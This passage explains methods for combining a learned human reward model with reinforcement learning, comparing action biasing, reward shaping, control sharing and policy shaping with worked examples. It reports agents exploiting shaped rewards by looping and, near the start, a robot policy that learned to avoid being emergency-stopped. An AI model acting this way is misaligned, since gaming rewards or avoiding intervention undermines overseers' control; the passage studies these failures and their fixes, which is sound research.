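Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain when a reward function learned from preferences should produce such loops in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). They argue that people prefer the clip with the better decisions, not the one with the higher total reward. If so, the program learns an approximate advantage, measured against the best possible behaviour. An exact advantage would be harmless as a reward at any discount factor, because the best action in each state would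 get 0 and every other action less, so no loop could have a positive total. A learned approximation has errors, and if it gives the best action in some states more than 0, a loop through those states can have a positive total. The harm depends on the total reward of the most rewarding loop. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by adding transitions from absorbing states to the training data.

A person can also end an episode by stopping the robot. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a robot policy continued to learn while an expert could press an emergency stop. When the program treated each stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the researchers set the reward for interventions to zero, because a stopped robot lost all the other reward it could have earned. They solved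 the problem by treating the stop as an interruption, so that the episode still ended but the program kept counting the value of the state that would have come next.

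## Eight ways to add a trained human model to reinforcement learning

Many tasks have a reward function that defines good performance. A person can still help an agent learn such a task faster, but the human reward is only advice, and the environment reward determines which behaviour is best. The simplest way to use the advice is to add the two rewards together, as Thomaz and Breazeal did in Sophie's Kitchen. In 2010, Knox and Stone compared a version of this method with seven others. The eight methods differ in how they discount human reward. Some lead the agent to add up the human reward it expects in future, while others use only the predicted human reward for its next action.

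### Training first, reinforcement learning second

In the 2010 experiments, a person first trained a TAMER agent in the usual way, which produced a human reward model, Ĥ. The person then left, and Ĥ stayed fixed. A second agent learned the same task from environment reward, guided by Ĥ. Knox and Stone hoped the second agent would match TAMER's fast start and then exceed the performance at which TAMER plateaued.

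The second agent used Sarsa(λ). After each step, this algorithm moves the Q-value of the action the agent has just taken towards the reward plus γ times the Q-value of the next action. It also applies the same correction to earlier actions, multiplied by γλ for each step further back.

Knox and Stone wanted methods that a designer could add to any algorithm that learns Q-values. They also required the influence of Ĥ to fade, either over time or as the agent returned to similar states, so that a trainer's mistakes would not change which policies are best in the long run. They tuned Sarsa(λ) without human help and used the same settings for every method.

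In three of the eight methods, the human model's influence fades because the program multiplies the combination weight β by 0.98 at the end of each episode. Half of the initial weight remains after 34 episodes, a tenth after 114, and about 0.004% after 500.

### What each method changes

The 2020 survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* sorts methods of this kind by the stage of learning they alter: the reward, the value function, the policy or the decision. A similar grouping works for Knox and Stone's eight methods. In 2011, they named four of them reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing.

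| What changes | Method | Rule | Does β decay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Yes |
| Reward | Shaping by state | R′ = R + β[φ(new state) − φ(previous state)], where φ(s) is the highest Ĥ(s, a) in s | No |
| Q-function | Initial Q-values | Train Q(s, a) to match βĤ(s, a) before learning starts | No |
| Q-function | Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) wherever the algorithm uses Q | No |
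| Inputs | Added feature | Append Ĥ(s, a) to the inputs of the Q-function | No |
| Actions | Added action | Add "take the action with the highest Ĥ" to the available actions | No |
| Choice of action only | Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Yes |
| Choice of action only | Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | Yes |

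Reward shaping treats Ĥ as part of the environment reward, so the agent receives some predicted human reward at every step.

Shaping by state gives the agent a reward for moving to a state where the trainer would strongly approve of at least one action. Knox and Stone chose this form because of a theorem that, under certain conditions, adding a reward of this form does not change the best policy.

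The two methods that change the Q-function treat human reward as an estimate of return. The researchers set the initial Q-values by training the Q-function on 100,000 random state-action pairs. Q augmentation leaves the stored Q-values alone and adds βĤ whenever the algorithm uses them to choose an action or calculate an update. Its β never decays, but the updates push Q + βĤ towards the true return, so the learned Q can gradually correct errors in βĤ.

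The Q-function in these experiments was a weighted sum of features of the car's position and velocity. The added feature let the agent learn how much weight to give Ĥ, starting from a weight the designer chose. The added action let it learn in which states to follow the trainer's model. Taylor and Stone had used similar methods in 2007 to transfer knowledge from one task to another.

Action biasing and control sharing do not change the learning rule. The agent still updates its Q-values from environment reward, and Ĥ affects only which actions it learns about. Knox and Stone compare this to learning from demonstrations. Control sharing chooses each action using either Ĥ or the agent's own policy. Action biasing is gentler because a large difference in Q-values can outweigh a weak preference in Ĥ.

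### Results in mountain car

Knox and Stone tested the eight methods in mountain car, where the environment reward is −1 for each step before the goal. At the time, mountain car was the only task in which both TAMER and algorithms such as Sarsa(λ) had worked well.

Knox and Stone used reward models from two of the 19 people who had trained mountain car agents. One model had produced an agent of roughly average performance and represented a typical trainer, and the other had produced the best of the 19 agents. Both models' predictions fell between −1 and 1. Each agent learned for 500 episodes, and every combination was run at least 30 times. For each method with a parameter to set, they tried four to six powers of ten as its value and reported the one with the highest total reward.

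They judged each method by its total reward over all 500 episodes and by its performance in the last 100. The table gives results for agents whose Q-values started at about −120, since nearly every method did better that way than starting at 0. The baseline for total reward is Sarsa(λ) alone starting at 0, because it did better from there.

| Method | Total reward, compared with Sarsa(λ) alone | Performance in the last 100 episodes |
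|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Highest of all methods | Better, roughly tied for best |
| Control sharing | Second highest | Better, about equal to action biasing |
| Reward shaping | Higher | Better |
| Q augmentation | Higher | Better |
| Initial Q-values | Not consistently higher | Better |
| Shaping by state | Slightly higher with the best trainer's model | Marginally better with one model |
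| Added action | Higher with the best trainer's model, much lower with the typical one | No improvement |
| Added feature | Lower | No improvement |

The combinations also had to beat a TAMER agent that followed Ĥ and ignored environment reward. With the typical trainer's model, several methods beat this agent on both measures. With the best trainer's model, the TAMER agent performed well from the first episode, and only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward.

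The successful methods did more than speed up learning. When Knox and Stone gave Sarsa(λ) alone 1,000 episodes, it averaged −102.8 per episode over the last 100 when started at 0, and −98.8 when started at −120. Almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 episodes were still ahead, with only half as many episodes of learning.

### Why some methods failed

Adding Ĥ as a feature failed with both models. Most features in this Q-function describe a small region of positions and velocities, so an update in one place has little effect elsewhere. But each change to Ĥ's weight alters the value of every action in every state. Knox and Stone note that algorithms like Sarsa(λ) often learn poorly with features that apply everywhere.

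Three of the four least successful methods (the added feature, the added action and the initial Q-values) changed the Q-function or its inputs before learning began. The researchers had tuned Sarsa(λ)'s settings for the original Q-function, and they suspected that these changes made the settings unsuitable. If so, the methods did poorly partly because the researchers chose not to retune.

Shaping by state had little effect, probably because trainers mostly use reward to compare the actions available in one state, not to compare states. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for the best action wherever the car is. Then φ(s) is 1 in every state, the differences between states are all 0, and the agent learns nothing from Ĥ. Knox and Stone add that people might give more information about states if they were training an agent that could use it.

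They also noticed that all three methods with a gradually decaying weight were among the best four. This is weak evidence that decay itself helps, since the methods also differed in other ways and Q augmentation succeeded with a constant weight.

### Why low initial Q-values helped

Designers often start Q-values high so that the agent will try every action. In mountain car, 0 is a high starting value because every real return is negative.

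This works against a trainer's advice. Suppose Ĥ is highest for accelerating left in some state, and the car then takes 100 more steps to reach the goal. At γ = 1, that action's Q-value moves towards −100.

| Initial Q-values | Recommended action after learning | Actions not yet tried | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | The untried actions |
| −120 | −100 | −120 | The recommended action |

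When action values start at 0, following the trainer's advice makes the recommended actions look worse. Under action biasing, βĤ would have to favour the recommended action by more than 100 to keep the agent following the advice. The agent can learn that the other actions are overvalued only by trying them, but Ĥ steers it away from them.

Knox and Stone chose −120 because they had seen that a good policy could reach the goal in about 120 steps from any state. The value is therefore low only compared with what a good policy achieves. If Ĥ led the agent to take a route of 200 steps, the value of the chosen action would fall towards −200, and the untried actions at −120 would look better. The starting value gives the agent some protection when Ĥ is wrong, but the designer needs a fair idea of how well a good agent performs. A good action that the trainer overlooked also starts at −120, so the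 agent may try it only through an occasional random move.

### The best four methods on a second task

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four best methods. They repeated the mountain car experiment and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The environment reward in cart pole is 1 for every step the pole stays close enough to vertical, so longer episodes earn more reward.

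For mountain car, the researchers rebuilt reward models from the same two training records and ran each method at least 40 times, with 500 episodes per run. For cart pole, one of the two authors trained a single model, and each agent learned for 150 episodes. All agents started with low Q-values. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER agent in total reward and in performance at the end of the run.

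| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures and TAMER at the end | Full success, but significantly less reward than the two above |
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures and TAMER at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) alone |

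These results use each method's best β. A designer with a new task doesn't know that value, so Knox and Stone also compared the methods over a range of β values. They looked at how badly each method did at its worst β, how wide a range of β helped, and whether any single value worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

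Knox and Stone conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update to the Q-values. Action biasing and control sharing affect only the choice of action, while reward shaping affects only the update. Q augmentation affects both, and its results fell in between.

Most earlier proposals for combining human reward with reinforcement learning used reward shaping, perhaps because both signals are called "reward". Researchers usually present reward shaping as a way to guide exploration. Knox and Stone object that it does this only indirectly, by "precariously tampering with the reward signal". They argue that action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from its own experience.

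### One state under three methods

Suppose a mountain car agent needs to accelerate left, away from the flag, to gain speed. Its Q-values are still inaccurate and favour accelerating right. The trainer's model favours accelerating left, and β is 10.

| Action | Q | Ĥ | Q + 10Ĥ | Environment reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate left | −100 | 0.6 | −94 | −1 | 5 |
| Coast | −98 | 0.1 | −97 | −1 | 0 |
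| Accelerate right | −96 | −0.4 | −100 | −1 | −5 |

With action biasing, the agent compares the values of Q + 10Ĥ and accelerates left at once. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, γ is 1, and the next action has a Q-value of −96. Ignoring the corrections to earlier actions, the Q-value of accelerating left becomes

−100 + 0.1 × (−1 − 96 + 100) = −99.7

The calculation contains no human reward, so the Q-value moves towards −97, the agent's current estimate of the environment return.

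With reward shaping, the agent compares the Q-values alone and accelerates right. It then receives −5, and the Q-value of that action becomes

−96 + 0.1 × (−5 − 96 + 96) = −96.5

If the next action always has a Q-value of −96, the agent has to accelerate right in this state five times before that action's value drops below that of coasting. It then coasts and receives a shaped reward of 0, which raises the value of coasting from −98 to −97.8. The agent could keep coasting for a long time, because it learns that accelerating left has a shaped reward of 5 only if it happens to try that action. Even then, the Q-value of accelerating left moves towards 5 − 96 = −91, which overstates the environment return by 6 from this one step.

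Q augmentation also picks left immediately, because it adds βĤ when choosing, but it uses the augmented values in the update too. If Ĥ is 0.5 for the next action, the bracket in the update becomes −1 + (−96 + 5) − (−100 + 6) = 2, compared with 3 for action biasing. The difference is 10 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −1, the weighted change in predicted human reward from one action to the next. This makes Q augmentation nearly the same as an older form of reward shaping called look-ahead advice.

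In this example, action biasing keeps the car accelerating left only while β is above 4. At a decay of 0.98 per episode, β reaches 4 after about 45 episodes, and from then on the learned Q-values determine the action. By that point, the agent needs to have learned from environment reward to accelerate left if that is the best action. If the trainer was wrong, the agent can find a better one.

### Two discount factors in one agent

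Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, explain the difference between reward shaping and action biasing in terms of discounting. Under reward shaping, the agent learns the return from the sum of two rewards, which is the same as the sum of two returns:

Q(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) + Q_H(s, a)

Q_R is the return from environment reward, and Q_H is the return from weighted human reward. Reward shaping applies the same discount factor to both, but a designer could discount human reward separately. If the discount factor for human reward is 0, Q_H is just βĤ(s, a). The agent then picks the action with the highest Q_R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), which is action biasing.

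Reward shaping and action biasing are therefore near opposite extremes in how much they discount future human reward. Reward shaping applies the discount factor for environment reward, which is usually at or near 1, so the agent is almost as far-sighted about human reward as it can be. Action biasing makes the agent fully myopic about human reward but leaves it far-sighted about the task. Control sharing is also myopic about human reward, because it takes the action with the highest Ĥ now.

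When human reward is the only signal, a designer must choose between a high and a low discount factor. Combining it with environment reward can avoid that choice. Human reward guides the agent from step to step and environment reward defines the task's goal, so the agent can plan ahead without summing future human reward.

The comparison of methods doesn't show that 0 is the best discount factor for human reward in a combined agent, because none of these experiments tried a value between the two ends of the range. Knox and colleagues suggest a small positive value might help an agent that learns from human reward alone.

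### How reward shaping can bring back positive circuits

Knox and Stone described positive circuits in September 2012, after both of these studies, but the same reasoning applies to reward shaping. In mountain car, the environment reward is −1 per step, so every loop lowers the agent's total reward. This gives the agent an incentive to finish, but adding βĤ can cancel it.

If β is 10 and Ĥ averages 0.5 around some loop, the average reward per step is 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4. At γ = 1, the agent then gets more reward by staying in the valley than by reaching the flag. The loop's net reward per step becomes negative when β falls below 2. If β is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, that takes 80 episodes, since 0.98⁸⁰ is just under 0.2.

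| Initial β | Average Ĥ above which a loop pays | Net reward per step when Ĥ averages 0.5 | Episodes until that is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 49 | 194 |

The designer has a narrow range of β to work with, because a small β gives the trainer little influence and a large one makes even faint praise worth seeking for the agent. Knox and colleagues report that when training came first, the largest weight that worked was 10 for reward shaping and 100 for action biasing, which fits this account.

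The 80-episode figure also depends on every episode ending. β decays only at the end of an episode, so an agent that loops in a task without a time limit keeps its initial β and can loop indefinitely.

Reward shaping can create positive circuits, but it doesn't always. It improved on Sarsa(λ) in mountain car, so the agents must usually have reached the flag. A positive circuit also requires enough praise around the whole loop. Positive circuits can't explain the poor result in cart pole, because the agent is supposed to keep going for as long as possible, and extra reward for doing so does no harm.

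Action biasing does not give the agent this incentive, because praise never enters the Q-values. If Ĥ predicts praise for going round a loop, the agent may do so for a while, but each lap lowers its total environment reward. The Q-values of the looping actions fall until another action looks better despite the bias.

*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, did find loops under reward shaping. The experiments used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road. A program stood in for the trainer and labelled actions right or wrong while the agent learned. In Frogger, the environment reward was −1 per step, and agents could loop for ever if a label was worth more than 1, so the researchers had to set it to exactly 1. In Pac-Man, agents stepped back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost approached and drove them away. Griffith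 and colleagues say this can happen when feedback is infrequent or sometimes wrong. Missing labels probably matter because an agent can be rewarded for the right steps in a loop without being punished for all the wrong ones.

### How far the results carry over

The evidence for Knox and Stone's ranking comes from three trainer models and two small tasks. The two mountain car studies used the same two people's training records, so the second study retested the method without new trainers. The cart pole trainer was a researcher who knew how the agent learned. All the agents used Sarsa(λ). Knox and Stone had no reason to expect different results from other algorithms that learn Q-values, but they did not test any. Their results don't apply to algorithms that search for a policy without estimating Q-values.

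Griffith and colleagues' experiments support only part of the ranking. They compared three of the methods using Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that tracks the uncertainty in its estimates. The table shows each method's gain in total reward over 300 episodes compared with learning without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Simulated feedback | Game | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
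|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| On every action, always correct | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Action biasing had the highest average of the three methods in these four cases and in four others with less frequent or less accurate feedback, though its lead over reward shaping was often small compared with the variation between runs. Control sharing also influences the choice of action, but it had the lowest average in all eight cases, so that influence alone is not enough to make a method work.

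The set-up may explain some of the difference. Knox and Stone's agents had a finished model that could generalise to states the trainer had never judged, while these agents stored feedback separately for each state as it came in. Control sharing follows the human's preferred action outright, so it performs worst when the agent has little feedback on a state and β is still high. Griffith and colleagues also note that control sharing never uses both sources of information in the same decision.

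Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related doubt, suggesting that acting on the agent's choices may be better only when the person makes few mistakes and has enough influence on learning. Their algorithm runs one of the four methods for an episode, records the environment reward the agent earned, and becomes more likely to use the methods that have earned the most. They report that it did better than any single method in a small Pac-Man game and in cart pole.

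Choosing β is a more practical problem. In 2010, Knox and Stone compared each method at its best β, which they found by running the whole experiment at several values. A designer who has to do the same loses much of the time the trainer was supposed to save. The 2012 tests over a range of β show that action biasing and control sharing are less sensitive to its value than reward shaping, but they don't give a rule for setting it in a new task.

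Griffith and colleagues found that the right weight depends on both the trainer and the task. In Pac-Man, when feedback was fairly accurate, a large reward value for each label made action biasing better than learning alone. When only 55% of the labels were correct, the same value made action biasing far worse, and ignoring the feedback gave the best result. When they moved from a 4-by-4 version of Frogger to a 6-by-6 one with 33,360 states and kept the old settings, all three methods had almost no effect, because the human influence faded long before the agent had learned the game.

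A decay of 0.98 per episode has the same limitation. It suited a task that Sarsa(λ) can learn within a few hundred episodes, but in a task that takes 50,000, the trainer's influence would be gone after the first 1%. One alternative is to base β on what the agent has learned. Knox and Stone describe work by Sridharan (2011) on keepaway, a simulated football task in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. Sridharan used action biasing and raised β when the learned Q-values and Ĥ tended to be highest for the same actions. Action biasing improved learning there too, although this rule gives the trainer the least influence when she and the agent disagree.

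## Training by a person while the agent learns from the environment

In the tests of the eight methods, the trainer had finished before the second agent began to learn. This order suits a task in which a person can train the agent in simulation before costly trials begin. It doesn't help someone who watches a robot learn from environment reward for an hour and only then sees what it is doing wrong. Knox and Stone therefore built a version called simultaneous TAMER+RL, in which the agent always learns Q-values from environment reward and a person can start or stop training at any point.

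A fixed decay of β doesn't fit this setting. If β shrinks by 2% per episode from the start, a trainer who steps in after 60 episodes has 30% of the original influence, and one who steps in after 200 has less than 2%. Restarting the decay whenever she returns would fix the timing, but it would also restore the influence of Ĥ in parts of the task she has never trained, where its predictions are little more than guesses.

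The trainer also needs to see the agent respond quickly so that she can learn how to teach it. But if the agent completely followed her first few signals, it would abandon the policy it had already learned, and she could no longer praise the good parts of that policy and criticise the bad ones. As a compromise, Knox and Stone let her influence grow as she trains.

### A weight that follows the training

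Knox and Stone's program describes the agent's situation with a set of features. In mountain car, these are bell-shaped functions in a grid over position and velocity. A feature is close to 1 when the car's position and velocity are near the feature's centre, and close to 0 when they are far from it. For each feature, the program keeps a trace between 0 and 1 that records how recently the trainer was active in that region. They adapted the idea from eligibility traces in reinforcement learning and call this part of the program the eligibility module.

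During training, each trace rises in proportion to its feature:

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a fᵢ)

At all other time steps, the program multiplies every trace by a number slightly below 1. The combination weight is then

β = c_s (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

The term e · f is the sum of each trace times its feature, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. The fraction is therefore an average of the traces, weighted by how active each feature is now. It measures how much the current situation overlaps with recently trained ones. The constant c_s is the largest value β can take.

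Suppose there are only three features, with traces of 1, 0.5 and 0, and c_s is 100.

| Where the car is | Features | Overlap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the trainer has been active | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 90 |
| Far from there | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 5 |

If Ĥ is 0.4 higher for accelerating left than for accelerating right, action biasing raises left's score relative to right's by 36 in the first state and by only 2 in the second. An agent whose Q-values are 10 higher for right would therefore go left in the first state, following the trainer, and right in the second, following its own experience.

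Knox and Stone set a to 0.2, so five training steps at the centre of a feature raise its trace from 0 to 1. The traces decay much more slowly than they rise. In an earlier version of the module, they lost 0.02% per step without human reward, which left about a tenth of the trainer's influence after 100 episodes of mountain car. Because the traces decay at every step rather than every episode, the trainer's influence eventually fades even if the agent is stuck in a loop.

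The module tracks where and when the trainer was active, not whether she was right, so a careless trainer gets as much weight as a good one. The designer still has to choose c_s. Knox and Stone took values near the top of the range that had worked when training came first, using 100 for action biasing in mountain car and 200 in cart pole. The best weight can differ a lot between projects. In two recent projects that read human feedback from brain signals, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) found that a fixed weight of 0.7 worked best, while *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) found that 0.3 worked best and that learning levelled off or declined at 0.4 and above.

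### Reward shaping fails after the trainer leaves

In 2011, Knox and colleagues tested the earlier version of the module by comparing action biasing with reward shaping on the mountain car task. Two of the researchers acted as trainers. Each training session lasted 10 episodes and began at the start of a run or after 20 or 60 episodes. Each trainer completed ten sessions for every combination of method and starting time, for a total of 120 sessions. Every agent learned for 500 episodes.

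Action biasing earned significantly more reward than Sarsa(λ) alone at all three starting times. The result for training that began after 60 episodes is the least certain, because correcting for differences in the cars' starting positions makes its confidence interval overlap slightly with that of the better Sarsa(λ) agent.

Reward shaping also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and took about another 100 episodes to recover. Each update had added more future praise to the Q-values. Knox and colleagues concluded that human reward needs a different discount factor from environment reward, and saw the result as support for TAMER's choice of γ = 0. Positive circuits would produce the same pattern, since they become attractive only once the Q-values include enough future praise, but the learning curves alone can't confirm that the agents were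 looping.

Action biasing also worked with bad reward models. Some of the models would have made a TAMER agent loop forever from certain starting positions. Action biasing with these models produced an average reward per episode within one point of the average with sound models at every starting time.

### Starting early or late

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the revised module on mountain car and cart pole. They used action biasing and control sharing, the two methods that had done best when a person trained the agent before it learned from the environment. One of the two researchers was the only trainer.

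| Task | Length of run | Training from the start | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 500 episodes | 16 episodes | 12 episodes, after 20 without a trainer |
| Cart pole | 150 episodes | 12 episodes | 8 episodes, after 25 without a trainer |

By the time the later training began, the Sarsa(λ) agent had improved a lot but still had obvious flaws.

Both methods earned more reward than Sarsa(λ) alone in both tasks, regardless of when training began. The smallest improvement was for control sharing in cart pole with later training, which still earned almost twice as much reward. But each combination of task, method and starting time had only three runs, too few for statistical significance. Larger samples would take a lot of trainer time, because every run needed its own live session of about 8 minutes in mountain car or 15 in cart pole. When training comes first, researchers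 can reuse one trainer's record for any number of runs and settings.

Agents with a trainer from the start earned more over a whole run than agents that got one later, as expected, since they had help for longer. But a trainer who arrives at episode 20 can't use this result to decide whether to keep what the agent has learned or erase it and start again. To answer that question, Knox and Stone counted the later group's episodes only from when training began. They dropped as many episodes from the end of the other group's runs as they had left out of the later group's, so that both groups covered 480 episodes in mountain car and 125 in cart pole.

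In three of the four comparisons, the agents that had already learned from environment reward did better, and in the fourth the two groups were about equal. The experienced agents had also received fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call the benefit of training after earlier learning conclusive, which is too strong a claim for groups of three runs with a single trainer. A benefit is plausible, though, because the Q-values already contain information about the task that the trainer would otherwise have to supply.

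### Why control sharing can confuse a trainer

Control sharing uses Ĥ to select the action with probability β, so the agent can switch abruptly between two policies and mix good and bad actions within a fraction of a second. Knox and Stone note that this erratic behaviour makes it harder to give clear feedback.

The trainer's reaction time adds to the problem. In the 2011 version of mountain car, the agent took seven steps per second, so TAMER's window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds covers about three steps. If β is 0.5, the chance that the same policy chose all three actions is one in four. A trainer who means to reward an action chosen from the human model will usually also reward some of the other policy's actions. This does no harm where the two policies agree, but the trainer's corrections matter most where they differ.

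Action biasing adds the two sources before choosing an action, so the agent's behaviour changes only when the total favours a different action. It can also use a separate grid of traces for each action. Control sharing must use one grid for all actions, because the program decides who is in control before it picks an action.

In mountain car, Knox and Stone set c_s to 2 for control sharing, which reduced the switching. Any β of 1 or more gives Ĥ full control, so the agent always followed Ĥ where the overlap was at least 0.5 and switched only in less familiar states. In cart pole, c_s was 1, so some switching remained wherever the overlap was incomplete. Control sharing still beat Sarsa(λ) there, but the trainer knew how the agent worked and would have expected the switching, which an ordinary user might not.

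### More weight when the policies agree

Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, based the weight on how well the person's feedback matches what the agent has learned. The program keeps several of the best policies it has found from environment reward, together with a separate policy built from the human feedback. For each learned policy i, it measures performance pᵢ and the degree of match mᵢ, for example how often the two policies choose the same action. The weight is

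w = Σ pᵢmᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Suppose one Tetris policy clears 300 lines per game and agrees with the human policy on 80% of moves, while another clears 100 lines and agrees on 40%. The weight is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7. Agreement with the better policy counts for more. The program can update the weight after every episode, so a person who becomes tired or careless loses influence.

Four people with little knowledge of the tasks gave the feedback. In Tetris, they responded about twice per game on average. The agents they trained cleared significantly more lines than agents that learned from environment reward alone, and also more than agents whose weight on human feedback simply decayed after each episode. In keepaway, the simulated football task, the participants gave at most two signals per episode and deliberately made about one in ten wrong. Agents using the method still kept the ball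 longer than agents using Sarsa(λ) alone, and did best when the program spread each signal over recent actions to allow for the participants' reaction time.

These results show that even sparse and partly wrong feedback can help. But giving a low weight to a trainer who disagrees with the agent does the most harm early in learning, when the agent's own policies are poor and the trainer's advice is most useful. The program also uses a single weight for the whole task, so it can't give her feedback more weight in one part than in another.

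### Feedback as uncertain evidence

In policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, the trainer labels an action right or wrong. The algorithm, called Advise, treats each label as evidence about whether that action is the best one in that state, rather than converting it into reward. Its only parameter describing the trainer is C, the probability that a label is correct.

If exactly one action is best, each "right" label multiplies the odds that the labelled action is best by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C = 0.8. Each "wrong" label divides the odds by the same factor. The agent's own learning supplies a second set of probabilities. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which tracks uncertainty about each Q-value and so can estimate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then rescales the products to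 add up to 1.

Suppose the trainer has labelled accelerating left right twice and accelerating right wrong once, and has said nothing about coasting.

| Action | Agent's own probability | Right minus wrong labels | Combined, C = 0.8 | Combined, C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate left | 0.2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Coast | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Accelerate right | 0.5 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

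Three labels from a reliable trainer are enough to overturn the agent's preference, but they hardly matter if the trainer is barely better than chance. The method needs no decay schedule, because the agent's probabilities become more extreme as it learns and eventually outweigh a fixed set of labels. It is also fully myopic about human feedback. Labels affect only the choice of action in the state where the trainer gave them, whereas the agent applied a discount factor of 0.99 to environment reward.

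The next table compares policy shaping with action biasing in the same simulated experiments on Pac-Man and Frogger. The figures are gains over learning without feedback, measured as before.

| Simulated feedback | Pac-Man, action biasing | Pac-Man, policy shaping | Frogger, action biasing | Frogger, policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
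| Half of actions, 80% correct | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One action in ten, always correct | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Every action, 55% correct | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Policy shaping did better in six of the eight cases. It also improved learning in the larger version of Frogger, where the other methods had almost no effect. The comparison somewhat favours policy shaping, because the researchers gave Advise the true value of C in each case but kept the action biasing settings that had worked best with perfect feedback. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better. When they wrongly set C to 0.55 for a trainer who was right 80% of the time, most of the benefit disappeared.

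Multiplying the odds for every label also assumes that a trainer's errors are independent. But someone who misunderstands a situation will probably mislabel it every time. At C = 0.8, three identical mistakes multiply the odds in favour of a bad action by 64.

### Policy shaping with people

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested policy shaping with real trainers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Twenty-six volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. An agent then played 1,000 games using Q-learning and one person's labels, with C set to 0.7. The table gives its average score.

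| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

Human trainers did better than the simulated trainer, which was based on only one winning strategy and marked good moves as wrong if they belonged to another. Experiments with a simulated trainer can therefore underestimate how much human feedback helps.

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time, and the agent learned better when the program counted silence as approval. But the moves in the videos were mostly sensible, so approving all of them would also have helped. Telling people beforehand that silence would count as approval made their labels less useful.

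This study supports policy shaping as a way of using human judgements, but it didn't test human feedback during learning, because the volunteers finished before the agent started. The game also paused after every move, so reaction time wasn't a problem. Griffith and colleagues had also assumed that each label referred to the latest action, and left delayed feedback to future work.

The other practical difficulty is that a designer seldom knows C, the trainer's reliability. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended Advise to estimate the reliability of several trainers while the agent learns, by comparing their labels with one another and with what the agent has learned from environment reward. In a small Pac-Man game, agents that always assumed a reliability of 0.8 did poorly when the true value was different,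 while agents that estimated it did well at true values from 0.2 to 0.8. A trainer at 0.2 is still informative because she is wrong so often that the agent can reverse her labels. When the assumed value was correct, using it worked better than estimating it.

Erskine and colleagues also had the agent request labels for the moves it was least sure about. In a simulator of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, a virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range for 61% of the training period without labels, 80% with labels for randomly chosen moves, and 89% with labels for the moves the agent was least sure about. A program that had already learned the task supplied the labels, with errors added to imitate trainers of different quality.

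## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. This loop is a positive circuit like those that a trainer's praise creates, although here a written rule supplied the reward.

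A year later, other researchers proved that one kind of shaping reward can never cause this problem. Their result applies when the environment reward defines the best policy and a designer wants to add advice without changing it.

### Potential functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add any reward of the form

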